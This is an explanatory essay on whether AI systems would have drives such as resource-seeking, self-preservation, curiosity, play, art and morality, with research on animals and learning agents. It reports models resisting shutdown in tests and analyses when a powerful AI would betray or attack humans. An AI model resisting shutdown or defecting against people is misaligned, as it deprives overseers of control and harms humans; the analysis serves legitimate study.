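On the other hand, an AI's appetite for energy might far exceed any animal's appetite for food. Eating becomes unpleasant once an animal has had enough, but an instrumental goal such as acquiring energy has no built-in point at which the AI has enough. Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really were 32, because each check would make success slightly more certain. It would continue unless it had something better to do or the checks had some drawback.

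People often gather more than they need in order to gain status, friends and mates. Bostrom argues that a solitary machine, without these social motives, might still want a lot of resources, because advanced technology would make them more useful and easier to get. For example, once a machine could build a space probe that copied itself, it could reach much of the universe by launching one successfully.

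Philosophers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in it, but points out that we can't always tell which option would give an agent more power unless we know its final goals. For example, a ship makes a person more powerful if they want to cross an ocean but not a desert. The thesis is more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that none of the leading defences of the thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, is strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. The more modest claim that an agent can have a reason to stay switched on needs much less support, since it doesn't require the agent to have a reason to take over the world.

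The thesis also applies only to systems that act on final goals, as Drexler emphasizes. A language model can work out that a burglar should avoid the police without trying to avoid them itself. A translation program may be extremely capable and still stop once it has translated the text it was given. Drexler thinks people could carry out even enormous projects by giving AI systems limited tasks and making the decisions themselves. But if competition leads companies to give agents open-ended goals and little supervision, as Hendrycks expects, the thesis may well apply to those agents.

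### Why a model might resist shutdown

In some tests, language models have acted to avoid being shut down, as if they valued their own survival. We can't tell from these results why they did so.

The model may resist being shut down because it can't finish its task once it is off. If so, it should stop resisting when the task is complete or when it learns that another copy will take over. Alternatively, training may have taught the model to pursue staying in operation for its own sake. A model rewarded for completing long tasks could learn to push past interruptions, and might do so even with nothing left to finish, just as the game-playing agents went on collecting keys they didn't need. Or the model may be imitating the people and fictional robots who plead for their lives in the text it learned from, in which case it might behave differently in a situation that didn't resemble those stories.

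Drexler includes reinforcement learning and imitation among the ways a system could come to preserve itself. He thinks developers can change such tendencies more easily than they could change a survival drive like an animal's, because evolution organised the whole animal around that drive. Such a drive is also the least likely explanation for the test results, because developers choose models mainly for their usefulness and have not built anything like a hypothalamus into them.

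The other explanations are harder to separate, because a model could be trying to finish its task and imitating a frightened robot at the same time. Testers could learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as whether the task is already complete. The results would also help them find ways to get a model to accept shutdown. Promising that another copy will finish the work might be enough for a model that is trying to complete its task, but it would have no effect on one that had simply learned to keep going.

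## Would it be curious, play or make art?

Curiosity and play are more likely than hunger or pain to come with intelligence, because they seem to be linked to learning, and a general intelligence has to be able to learn. One theory links art to learning too, although art looks less useful.

### Which animals play

Biologists usually identify play by five criteria from the animal-behaviour researcher Gordon Burghardt. The behaviour has no immediate use, and the animal does it for its own sake. It looks different from the useful version of the same behaviour, and the animal repeats it, but not identically each time. The animal must also be relaxed, which rules out the pacing of a caged animal.

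Bumblebees seem to meet all five criteria. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, gave a colony a clear path from its nest to food, with small wooden balls lying loose on one side and stuck down on the other. Over 18 days, 45 bees left the path and rolled balls a total of 910 times, and one bee did so 117 times. The balls never provided food, and the bees didn't probe them for nectar or try to mate with them. In another experiment, bees found balls in a chamber of one colour and nothing in a chamber of another. When both chambers were later empty, the bees tended to choose the colour of the one that had held balls. Young bees rolled more balls than old ones, much as young mammals play more than adults.

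Octopuses play too. In *When do octopuses play?* (2006), Kuba, Byrne and colleagues gave Lego objects to 14 octopuses on seven consecutive days. Nine showed play-like behaviour, mostly after a couple of days exploring the objects. *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025) describes three animals that had learned to unscrew a test tube to get at a shrimp. After eating, each would let the floating cap drift away on the current, catch it, pull it in and let it go again.

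Kuba and colleagues think it highly unlikely that octopuses and vertebrates inherited play from a common ancestor. Play therefore probably evolved independently in the two groups, which biologists call convergent evolution. Octopuses also live alone, so play doesn't depend on companions.

Play is only loosely related to brain size. Kaplan (2020), in *Play behaviour, not tool using, relates to brain mass*, compared 35 species of Australian birds that play with 42 that do not. The two groups had similar body weights, but the players' brains averaged 7.3 grams and the others' 3.6 grams. Parrots that play also had larger brains than parrots that do not. Tool-using birds did not have larger brains for their size than other birds. *Do big-brained animals play more?* found that groups of mammals with larger brains contained more playful species, but the pattern did not hold within the rodents or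 within the primates. A later comparison of primates, *The coevolution of play and the cortico-cerebellar system in primates*, did find a link between play and particular brain regions, including the prefrontal cortex, which is important in planning.

Bees play even though their brains are tiny, so an animal doesn't need much intelligence to play. It is harder to say whether every intelligent animal plays. Ornithologists have reported play in only 13 of the 40 orders of birds, but they have studied few species closely enough to rule it out in the rest.

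### Why a kitten has to practise

Biologists aren't sure what play is for. According to *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl*, the most common theories are that it develops movement skills and mental abilities, but few experiments have tested them. In one that did, chickens encouraged to play together later became better social competitors. Insects may also learn from something like play. Neuroscientists at Harvard found that fruit flies learn the physical properties of balls by handling them. Some flies also choose to ride a small carousel, and *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster* (Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth, 2025) suggests that being spun around improves a fly's sense of its own body.

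If play is practice, a machine may not need it. Gwern Branwen's *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* uses the example of a kitten pouncing on imaginary prey. The kitten has to learn to hunt from scratch because its mother's brain can't be copied and its genes can't hold everything she has learned. A robot cat could receive a copy of a fully trained network when it was built. It would still have to adapt to quirks of its own body, such as a slightly stiff leg, but engineers can prepare the network for this by training it in simulations where the body behaves a little differently each time. Branwen expects a robot cat to adapt in seconds or minutes, whereas a newborn kitten needs at least half a year to become a competent hunter.

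This is a convincing reason to think most robots would not need to play. The first network still has to learn, and a simulated cat that falls over thousands of times while chasing simulated mice behaves rather like the kitten. But this learning has to happen only once for each model of robot, so the robots people meet could go straight to work.

### Rewarding surprise

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms and rewarded it only for reaching the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone never got there in any trial, so it had no success to learn from. With an added reward for curiosity, the agent learned in most trials to reach the last room every time.

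The curiosity reward, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues had introduced in 2017, pays the agent for being surprised. The agent predicts what its next action will lead to, and its reward is the size of its error:

reward = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is what the agent sees now, a is its action, and f(x, a) is its prediction of φ(x′), a list of numbers that summarizes what it sees next. If the agent predicts (3, 5) and gets (4, 7), its reward is 1² + 2² = 5. As it learns to predict familiar places, they stop giving it reward, so it has to go somewhere new to get more.

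In their main experiments, Burda and colleagues gave agents no reward except curiosity and ran them in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. In 75% of the Atari games, one version of the agent scored more points than an agent pressing buttons at random, although it got no reward for points. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, losing the last life restores the original wall. The agent had seen that wall many times and could predict it well, so seeing it again earned little curiosity reward. The agent therefore tried to stay alive, even though it had no survival drive.

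When curious agents controlled both sides in the table-tennis game *Pong*, their rallies grew longer until the game software broke down. This comes close to play by Burghardt's criteria, since the agents' only reward was the interest of the rally itself and no human had shown them how to do it. But researchers had built in the curiosity, so the experiment shows what a curious machine might do, not whether learning machines become curious by themselves. People had also designed the agents' games to keep curious people interested, which Burda and colleagues suggest may be why curiosity earned so many points.

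### The noisy television

An agent that is rewarded for surprise can get stuck in front of anything random. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so changing channels kept earning it rewards. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress, though some eventually learned to reach the last room consistently. Pathak's method was supposed to ignore things that the agent could not affect, such as leaves blowing about, but the agent could affect the television by changing the channel.

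Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a remedy that he had first proposed in 1991, which is to reward the agent for getting better at prediction. A good predictor can also compress data, meaning that it can store the same observations in fewer bits by exploiting their patterns. The reward is therefore the number of bits saved:

reward = L(old) − L(new)

L(old) is the number of bits the agent needed to store everything it has observed so far, and L(new) is the number it needs to store the same observations after improving its method.

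Suppose an agent observes a lamp 300 times and records whether it is on or off each time, which takes 300 bits. If the agent notices that the lamp repeats the sequence on, on, off, it can replace the record with a short rule. The table compares this lamp with one that is always off and one that is random, assuming that the rule takes 20 bits and that the agent already knows how to describe a lamp that never changes.

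| Lamp | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always off | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Repeats on, on, off | 300 | 20 | 280 |
| Random | 300 | 300 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its errors would prefer the random lamp, because it would always guess wrong about half the time. Schmidhuber's agent would prefer the lamp with a pattern, but only until it found the pattern. After that, it would get almost no reward from another 300 flashes and would look for something else.

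Schmidhuber calls an observation more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits that observer needs to describe it. He defines how interesting it is as the rate at which its beauty is increasing:

I = dB/dt

(up to a constant), where B is beauty and t is time. A thing can therefore be beautiful but dull, like a simple proof that a mathematician has known for years.

Both quantities depend on the learner. The digits of pi appear random to a learner that only counts how often each digit occurs, but a short program can produce all of them. Machines with different senses and ways of learning would therefore be curious about different things, and much of what fascinates us might not interest them.

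Learning progress is hard to measure reliably, and the noisy-television problem remains. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes making exploration robust to random distractions as an open problem, and proposes another way to reward learning progress.

### When curiosity is worth having

Branwen argues that curiosity helps only where the world contains things that an agent doesn't know but could find out. The agent must also be able to remember what it learns, use it, and live long enough for the learning to be worth the effort. Plants are never curious, because they could do little with the information.

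Suppose a robot picks 100 baskets of apples a day in a familiar orchard. A new orchard is equally likely to yield 150 or 50 baskets a day, and surveying it to find out which would reduce the robot's total harvest by 60 baskets. If the robot will work for ten more days, it can expect to pick 1,000 baskets without the survey and 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.5 × 1,000 − 60 = 1,190 with it, because it will stay in the old orchard if the new one is worse. If it has only one day left, the survey reduces the expected harvest from 100 baskets to 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 − 60 = 65.

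The evidence from animals for this condition on lifespan is mixed. In Kaplan's sample, birds that play with one another live 47 years on average, compared with 17 for birds that don't play at all. But octopuses play too, though they live only a few years.

Machines also have other ways to get information. They can learn from recordings of people, and Branwen points out that these include an enormous amount of video of people doing foolish stunts. They can also train in simulation, or share what thousands of robots happen to find. A fleet could even explore without any curious members. Each robot would act as if one particular theory of the world were certainly true, and the others would learn from its success or destruction.

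Schmidhuber accepts that a powerful enough learner would discover the value of exploration for itself. He would still build curiosity in, because it is so widely useful when rewards are rare that a machine with limited computing power shouldn't have to spend time discovering it.

This makes curiosity a good design choice in some circumstances, but not a requirement of intelligence. Any general intelligence will sometimes have to seek information, especially if it works on unsolved problems, where it has no one to copy. But it could do this purely as a means to other goals, without being interested in anything for its own sake. The orchard robot would have no reason to pay for a survey that couldn't change where it picked apples, whereas people read about the moons of Jupiter without expecting to use what they learn.

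### Are today's AI agents curious?

Several current training methods for language models are described in terms of curiosity. Some reward a model for giving answers that it was unlikely to give. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can earn this reward by writing incoherently, which is a version of the noisy television problem. Others use signals that have little to do with curiosity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a method called Intuitor, whose only reward is the model's confidence in its own answers.

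Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that today's language-model agents are not curious. They compare two agents investigating a new material. The first thinks up various hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and keeps notes on the failures. The second predicts what each possible experiment would show if each hypothesis were true, and runs the one it expects to learn the most from. It then revises its hypotheses and builds on the improvement. Only the second agent is curious by their definition, and they think most current systems resemble the first.

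One partial exception is a system called AutoDiscovery. It records how likely a language model judges a hypothesis to be before and after a test on real data, and steers its search towards tests that change that judgement. The system chooses its own questions, though people supply the data.

The definition is demanding, since it excludes an agent that forgets what it learned when its conversation ends. Amayuelas and colleagues also concede that something like curiosity could exist in a network without anyone having demonstrated it. They suggest offering an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and checking whether it prefers the more informative one.

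If they are right, systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work do it without curiosity of their own. This is possible partly because curious people had already explored the world and written down what they found. A machine built from scratch would not have that advantage, so a curiosity drive would be more useful to it.

### Three accounts of art

The psychologist Steven Pinker regards much of art as a by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes. He called music "auditory cheesecake" because, in his view, it gives us concentrated doses of sounds that our hearing evolved to pick out, much as cheesecake gives us concentrated doses of the fat and sugar we evolved to like.

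A machine that had inherited none of our pleasures would have no reason to share our art, but it might make art of its own to satisfy whatever its training had led it to seek. The agent with the remote control does this in a crude way, producing pictures whose only use is to trigger its reward.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that art evolved largely as a courtship display. A fine carving or a difficult song is evidence of skill and spare time. Male bowerbirds build elaborate structures out of sticks and decorate them with berries, shells and bottle tops, and females inspect them before choosing a mate. Miller's account predicts no art from a machine with no mates and no audience. The fact that people hum when they are alone is only weak evidence against it, because an evolved urge can operate where it serves no purpose, as sexual desire does in people who use contraception.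 A machine would not have inherited such an urge.

Schmidhuber thinks people make and enjoy art for the same reason they explore, which is the pleasure of discovering a pattern. We have nothing left to learn from a song we have just heard ten times, and a very strange one may seem like noise. We prefer something in between, where we can quickly learn a new pattern. He thinks this is why people who have studied Schoenberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than people who haven't.

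On Schmidhuber's account, even a solitary machine with no human examples would have a reason to make art if it had a drive to find new patterns. We might not recognise its art, because the patterns would suit its own senses and way of learning. It might be bored by a symphony but absorbed by the timing of signals in its own circuits. Schmidhuber considers artists and scientists very much alike, except that scientists state the patterns they find formally, so the machine might satisfy the same drive through mathematics and never make art.

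Schmidhuber's evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as the idiotic grin he noticed in the mirror whenever he made progress at juggling. The theory also has trouble explaining why people can love the same song for forty years when they know every note. He sets aside songs that we love for the memories they bring back, but this may exclude a good deal of what people value in music. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, can better account for such cases because they think a person can enjoy going over something familiar in a new mood. They also allow that fun may be peculiar to humans, or that other minds may enjoy things we would find tedious or couldn't imagine.

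### Making art without wanting to

A beautiful spider's web or computer-generated painting doesn't show that its maker wanted to create something beautiful. The spider needs its web to catch flies, and image generators produce paintings in any style on request because they learned from pictures people had made. A pianist who plays at a wedding for the fee may not want to play either, but most pianists also play when nobody is paying them.

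To find out whether a machine wants to make art, we could offer it something useless, as researchers did with bumblebees. We would give a machine that had learned without human examples materials and spare time, but no reward for how anything looked or sounded. If it kept arranging the materials in ways that served none of its tasks, its later behaviour could help us choose between the three accounts. If it stopped whenever nobody could see the results, the arrangements would probably be a display. If it lost interest in each pattern soon after mastering it, that would support Schmidhuber's account. If it kept making the same thing without seeming to tire of it, it would be more like the agent with the remote control.

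## Would it have morals?

Suppose an AI runs a corner shop, and a child hands it a twenty-pound note for a loaf of bread. The AI gives the correct change. To do this, it has to know what people consider fair. It may act on that knowledge only because cheats lose customers. Or it may care about the child, in which case it would give the correct change even if it knew nobody could find out.

A capable machine would probably understand human morality, since any AI that deals with people has to predict what will make them angry or grateful. But it could understand morality without sharing it, as an anthropologist can learn the rules of a taboo without believing in it. Whether the machine would also cooperate depends on what it could gain by cheating. Even if it did cooperate, it might not care about others for their own sake, and that would become very important if it ever stopped needing people.

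### Could reason alone make it moral?

Moral realists think some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes, much as 17 is prime. If they are right, an intelligent machine might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), there would then be a decent chance that humans and AI would agree on values. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would do what was right even if its designers told it to do otherwise.

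In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Leonard Dung discusses some evidence that intelligence helps people see what is right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they had other reasons to oppose the regime. They also had human instincts and upbringings, so we can't tell from their example what intelligence would do without those.

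A machine may also know what is right and not act on it, for instance because a stronger desire outweighs its moral motivation. Bostrom adds that fully grasping moral facts might require some faculty other than skill at prediction and planning. Even if everyone who fully grasped them acted on them, a machine could lack that faculty and still be extremely intelligent, just as someone with no sense of smell could run an efficient perfume factory.

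Dung accepts that the machine might know which goals are moral but thinks, like Häggström, that it would judge any new goal by its current one and so would usually keep the goal it had. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Such an AI might still know the answers without acting on them.

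Followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant think that reason itself requires morality. If I borrow money with a false promise to repay it, I depend on other people keeping their promises, since nobody would lend to me if everyone lied. I am making an exception for myself, which Kantians consider inconsistent. Christine Korsgaard has defended a view of this kind, and Allan Gibbard replied that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible (Petersen 2016, *Superintelligence as superethical*). If he thought that everyone should suffer, himself included, he would not be making an exception for himself. Consistency therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make an agent kind.

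### Would it have to reason about its goals?

Petersen's own argument that a superintelligence might be moral starts from how hard it is to write a goal down. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, whether clips that snap at a touch count, and whether anything still counts as a paperclip once all the paper and everyone who might use it have become paperclips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn its final goal.

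It is not obvious how a machine could do that. It can learn an instrumental goal, such as mining ore, by checking whether it leads to more paperclips. But if it checks its final goal against some further standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen replies that the standard can be coherence, or how well the machine's beliefs and aims all fit together. He thinks people learn their goals this way. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, he seems to us to have improved his goals rather than just swapped them.

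This is a fair description of a machine that thinks about what it wants, but machines can acquire goals without thinking about them. Training gave the CoinRun agents a tendency to run to the right, and they never considered whether their designers had meant them to fetch the coin. A more intelligent machine might reflect on a goal it had acquired this way, but it might not think the goal needed correcting.

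Petersen then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, like the man Parfit imagined. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself". An agent that makes long plans does have a good reason to avoid such conflicts.

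For software, the line between a future self and somebody else is blurred. A program can copy itself, merge with other programs or write its own replacement. It has much the same reason to cooperate with a replacement that shares its goal as with its own future self. Petersen argues that this reasoning also applies to the machine's makers. The machine will see that they designed it to pursue their goals, just as it designs its replacements to pursue its own, so it will try to work out what they wanted. A machine told to make paperclips would then realise that its makers wanted them for holding paper.

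A machine has much more reason to care about its replacements' goals than about its makers' wishes. Its replacements will carry on its work, so it needs them to share its goal, but its makers' wishes need not affect whether it succeeds. It may understand those wishes without adopting them, just as a man may understand why his parents raised him to take over the farm and still become a nurse.

Petersen also considers makers with bad intentions, such as a mad scientist who wants revenge on her old boss. He answers that she too inherited her goals from others, and that there is no sharp line between her goals and anyone else's. The machine would therefore look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which he thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is. But everyone's goals don't have to count equally just because there is no sharp line between them. There is no sharp line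 between close and distant relatives either, and most people care much more about their children than about their fourth cousins.

Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to specify in advance, such as making clips of an exact alloy, shape and size. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because all of his steps have to be true. Five independent steps that were each 80% likely would have only about a 33% chance of all being true. His 30% looks too high, because the steps backwards and outwards to everyone seem much less than 80% likely.

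### Where human morality came from

Evolution offers a better explanation of why people have morals. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same gene. Biologists express this as

r × B > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, both counted in surviving offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 0.5. Helping a sister to raise three more young at the cost of one of your own gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a tendency to help in such cases would spread.

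Animals can also benefit from helping non-relatives that return the favour. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, notes that chimpanzees seem inclined to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them. Where animals or people can watch each other, a reputation for fairness attracts more partners. These pressures could explain why people nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness.

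Street asks what we would think if we had evolved differently. If we were more like lions, mothers would not resent a male for killing their young. If we were like social insects, we might value our own lives only for their use to the community. She thinks natural selection shaped our unreflective feelings, which in turn shaped the moral views we reach by argument.

An AI built from scratch would have had no relatives and might never have needed a favour returned. *Against Coercion* suggests that it could still adopt the values that evolved in humans as part of its own worldview. This might happen if the AI developed among near equals it had to deal with repeatedly. Heylighen observes that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both helped them survive and grow. The two need not be connected in the same way in a machine.

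### Did evolution lead us to moral truths?

Street's paper is mainly about whether evolution is compatible with moral realism. Realists have to explain how natural selection relates to the moral truths they believe in. If it has no relation to them, we have been like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We might have reached the truth by luck, but most of our moral views are probably wrong. Careful thought won't correct them, because we can only test some of our values against others, and evolution has shaped them all.

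Realists can instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they recognised moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science. We can explain why parents value their children's survival by noting that parents who did so left more descendants. Saying that they were also right adds nothing to the explanation. Street concludes that moral truths depend on what we value.

Some realists reply that if survival really is good, evolution could have led us to believe so, and truly, without our ancestors detecting any moral truth. This is possible, but it assumes we already know that survival is good. Even if the reply succeeds, it explains only how animals that had to survive came to hold true moral views, and gives us no reason to expect the same of a machine with a different history. If Street is right, agreement between humans and machines is even less likely, because a machine could reason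 perfectly from different starting values and reach different conclusions without making a mistake.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine how arguments like Street's could affect an AI. In their example, you learn that somebody gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that evolution similarly undermines our preference for our own species or our desire for retribution. If they are right, developers may not want to pass those values on to an AI.

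An AI given human values might also change them after coming across such an argument. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the argument. Its premises are scattered across a huge amount of text, and a clever AI might notice that the argument was missing and take this as a sign that it was sound. Developers could train the AI to accept only good arguments of this kind, but it might learn the wrong lesson. For example, after learning to reject prejudice against other species as tribal, it might decide that caring about friends and family was tribal too.

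This danger exists only for a machine that wants its values to be justified. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would have no reason to care if it learned that its goal was an accident of training.

### When cooperation pays

Two agents that care nothing for each other may still cooperate if they expect to meet again. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version, each player can give up c points so that the other gains b points, where b is larger than c. The table shows your score if c is 1 and b is 3.

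| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

If you play only once, you do better by defecting, whatever the other player does. The same is true for the other player, so two selfish players both get 0, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Suppose instead that they play again and again, and that a point in the next round is worth γ times as much to them as a point now, where γ is between 0 and 1. We can also read γ as the chance that there will be another round. If the other player will cooperate until you defect and then never again, cooperating forever is worth

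(b − c) + γ(b − c) + γ²(b − c) + … = (b − c) / (1 − γ)

whereas defecting gets you b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore stable if

γ > c / b

which here means that γ must be above 1/3. If γ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting is worth 3. If γ is 0.2, cooperating is worth only 2.5, so you should defect.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived the same condition for machines that learn by reinforcement. They also studied a more forgiving strategy, in which both players defect for one round after a betrayal and then resume cooperating. A player who cheats saves the cost c now but loses one round of cooperation, so γ must be above c / (b − c), or 1/2 in our example. This strategy requires more patience, but it lets cooperation recover after an accident. In their simulations, the learners reliably discovered it.

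Cooperation can also survive among strangers if reputations spread. Geng and colleagues found that this requires γ × q to be above c / b, where q is the chance that a player can see another's reputation. With γ at 0.9 in our example, players need to see reputations more than 37% of the time.

### When one side is much stronger

These calculations assume that a cheat gets nothing once cooperation ends. A very capable machine might do quite well without us. If it could get s points a round by itself after betraying people, the condition for cooperation becomes

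γ > c / (b − s)

With the same costs and benefits as before, the machine has reason to cooperate only if γ is above 1/3 when s is 0, above 1/2 when s is 1, and above 2/3 when s is 1.5. Once s reaches 2, it gets as much alone as it would from cooperating, so no amount of patience is enough.

If the machine could copy itself, s would increase, because the copies could do work that it had needed people for. Punishment would be much less effective, because if we switched off one of a thousand copies for cheating, the other 999 could carry on with the same goal. A copy might also trade under a new name, which would reduce q. But customers who knew that all the copies behaved alike might stop trusting all of them after one cheated.

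The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose more by letting it pass, the machine will buy the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, it will limit what it takes so that people don't flee to a rival. If it has no rivals but is patient, it will leave people enough to keep producing, as a sensible dictator does. Even a machine with no long-term interest in people might pay them in advance to produce goods, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet.

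People become worse off at each stage of Thompson's argument, but he concludes that the worst outcome requires a machine that cares only about the short term and that people can neither punish nor escape. His argument also requires people to produce something the machine can't get more efficiently another way. A machine whose copies could mine and refine zinc better than any human would have little reason to keep human miners alive.

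A strong machine would have more reason to cooperate if it were not certain of winning. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the choice depends on how much the machine expects to gain from cooperation compared with aggression. If peace is worth 6 to it, victory 10 and defeat 0, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%.

A machine could even adopt something close to a moral motive for strategic reasons. Bostrom suggests that an agent whose partners don't trust it might make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let others check that it has adopted this goal. It would then keep a promise even when breaking it would better serve its other goals. But the others would need a reliable way to inspect its goals, and a machine could keep its promises to us without otherwise caring what happens to us.

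### Agents that learned to cooperate

Researchers have tested whether machines discover cooperation without human examples. According to *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), Leibo and colleagues found in 2017 that agents that learned independently ended up defecting, even when they would all have done better by cooperating. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues proposed agents that account for how their actions will change what the other player learns, and steer that player towards cooperation.

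In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced cooperation with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their agents played games of 100 rounds, half the time against another learning agent and half the time against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they were facing from how it played. They learned to cooperate, but when the researchers revealed who the opponent was, or trained the agents only against other learners, the agents ended up defecting on each other.

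The agents cooperated because they pressured each other into it, not out of goodwill. Each had learned to adapt during a game because it had to do well against so many opponents, and this made it vulnerable to extortion. When Weis and colleagues trained a new agent against an adaptable one, the new agent learned to push its opponent into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extortionists met, they pushed each other towards cooperation until both cooperated.

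Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that all played each other and kept adjusting their strategies in whichever direction would most improve their own score. When all the agents learned at the same speed, they eventually always defected and scored almost nothing. When some learned faster than others, the population eventually always cooperated in response to cooperation and forgave almost half of all defections.

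The difference came from the slow learners. At first, all the agents became less forgiving. By the time forgiveness had disappeared, many slow learners were still returning cooperation, so it paid others to cooperate with them. Wolfe and Plotkin show that an extra act of cooperation pays only if

r > c / b

where r is now how much more likely the other player is to cooperate after you cooperate than after you defect. A player who can't respond to what you do has an r of 0, and a selfish learner will never find it worthwhile to cooperate with them. People might be in that position if they faced a machine that they could neither reward nor punish.

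These experiments are good evidence that selfish machines can learn to cooperate without human examples, but whether they do can depend on small changes to the set-up. They provide almost no evidence about concern for others, because all the agents were pursuing their own reward. To test for concern, researchers could tell an agent that it is playing the last round. A purely selfish agent would then defect, but one that cared about its partner might not.

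### Intelligence without concern for others

Studying people who have little concern for others lets us test whether such concern is linked to intelligence in humans. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness and persistent antisocial behaviour. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* found no significant link between intelligence and either of two groups of psychopathic traits. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, a study of 60 offenders, found correlations of 0.12 to 0.19 between scores on a reasoning test and egocentric, callous and antisocial traits. None was statistically significant, though a study of that size could easily miss a weak link.

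People with psychopathic traits often seem to understand moral rules. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, note that many studies have found moral reasoning intact in such people. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) report a similar finding in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. We would expect this if someone could know that an act was wrong without caring very much.

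But the separation is not complete. In three studies, Cardinale and Marsh found that people with more psychopathic traits judged physical harm much as others did but were worse at judging whether it was acceptable to frighten someone. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that psychopathy is reliably associated with weaker sensitivity to moral norms. In *Relationship between psychopathic traits and ability emotional intelligence* (2022), a study of 63 male prisoners, Gómez-Leal, Megías-Robles and colleagues found that those who did worse on tests of emotional intelligence tended to be more callous. People may learn some of what they know about others' feelings by having those feelings themselves.

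Psychopathy is decent evidence that ordinary human intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for others. It doesn't rule out that far greater intelligence would lead to such concern. We also can't learn from it what a mind with no concern at all would be like, because psychopathic traits vary in degree, and a callous person still has a human brain and usually grew up among people who cared about others.

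### Could engineers build kindness in?

If people can be intelligent without being kind, kindness may depend on particular mechanisms in the brain. In Steven Byrnes's model, these would include genetically specified instincts, much like the circuits for hunger. Some AI safety researchers hope to learn how these instincts work and build a version of them into a machine.

A crude version already exists. In 2018 Hughes and colleagues added a dislike of inequality to the rewards of learning agents, as *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* notes. Economists commonly write this preference as

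utility = own reward − α × (shortfall) − β × (advantage)

where the shortfall is how much less you received than the other player, the advantage is how much more you received, and α and β are how much you mind each. Suppose that you defect in our prisoner's dilemma while the other player cooperates. You get 3 and they get −1, so your advantage is 4. If β is 0.5, your utility is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, which is less than the 2 you would have had from cooperating.

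An agent with a built-in concern for others would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates, even if they interact only once and nobody could punish it for doing otherwise. Such a concern could therefore work where strategy fails. A machine that had it would not lose it merely by becoming stronger than everyone else, and might even protect it, since an agent generally has reason to keep the goals it has.

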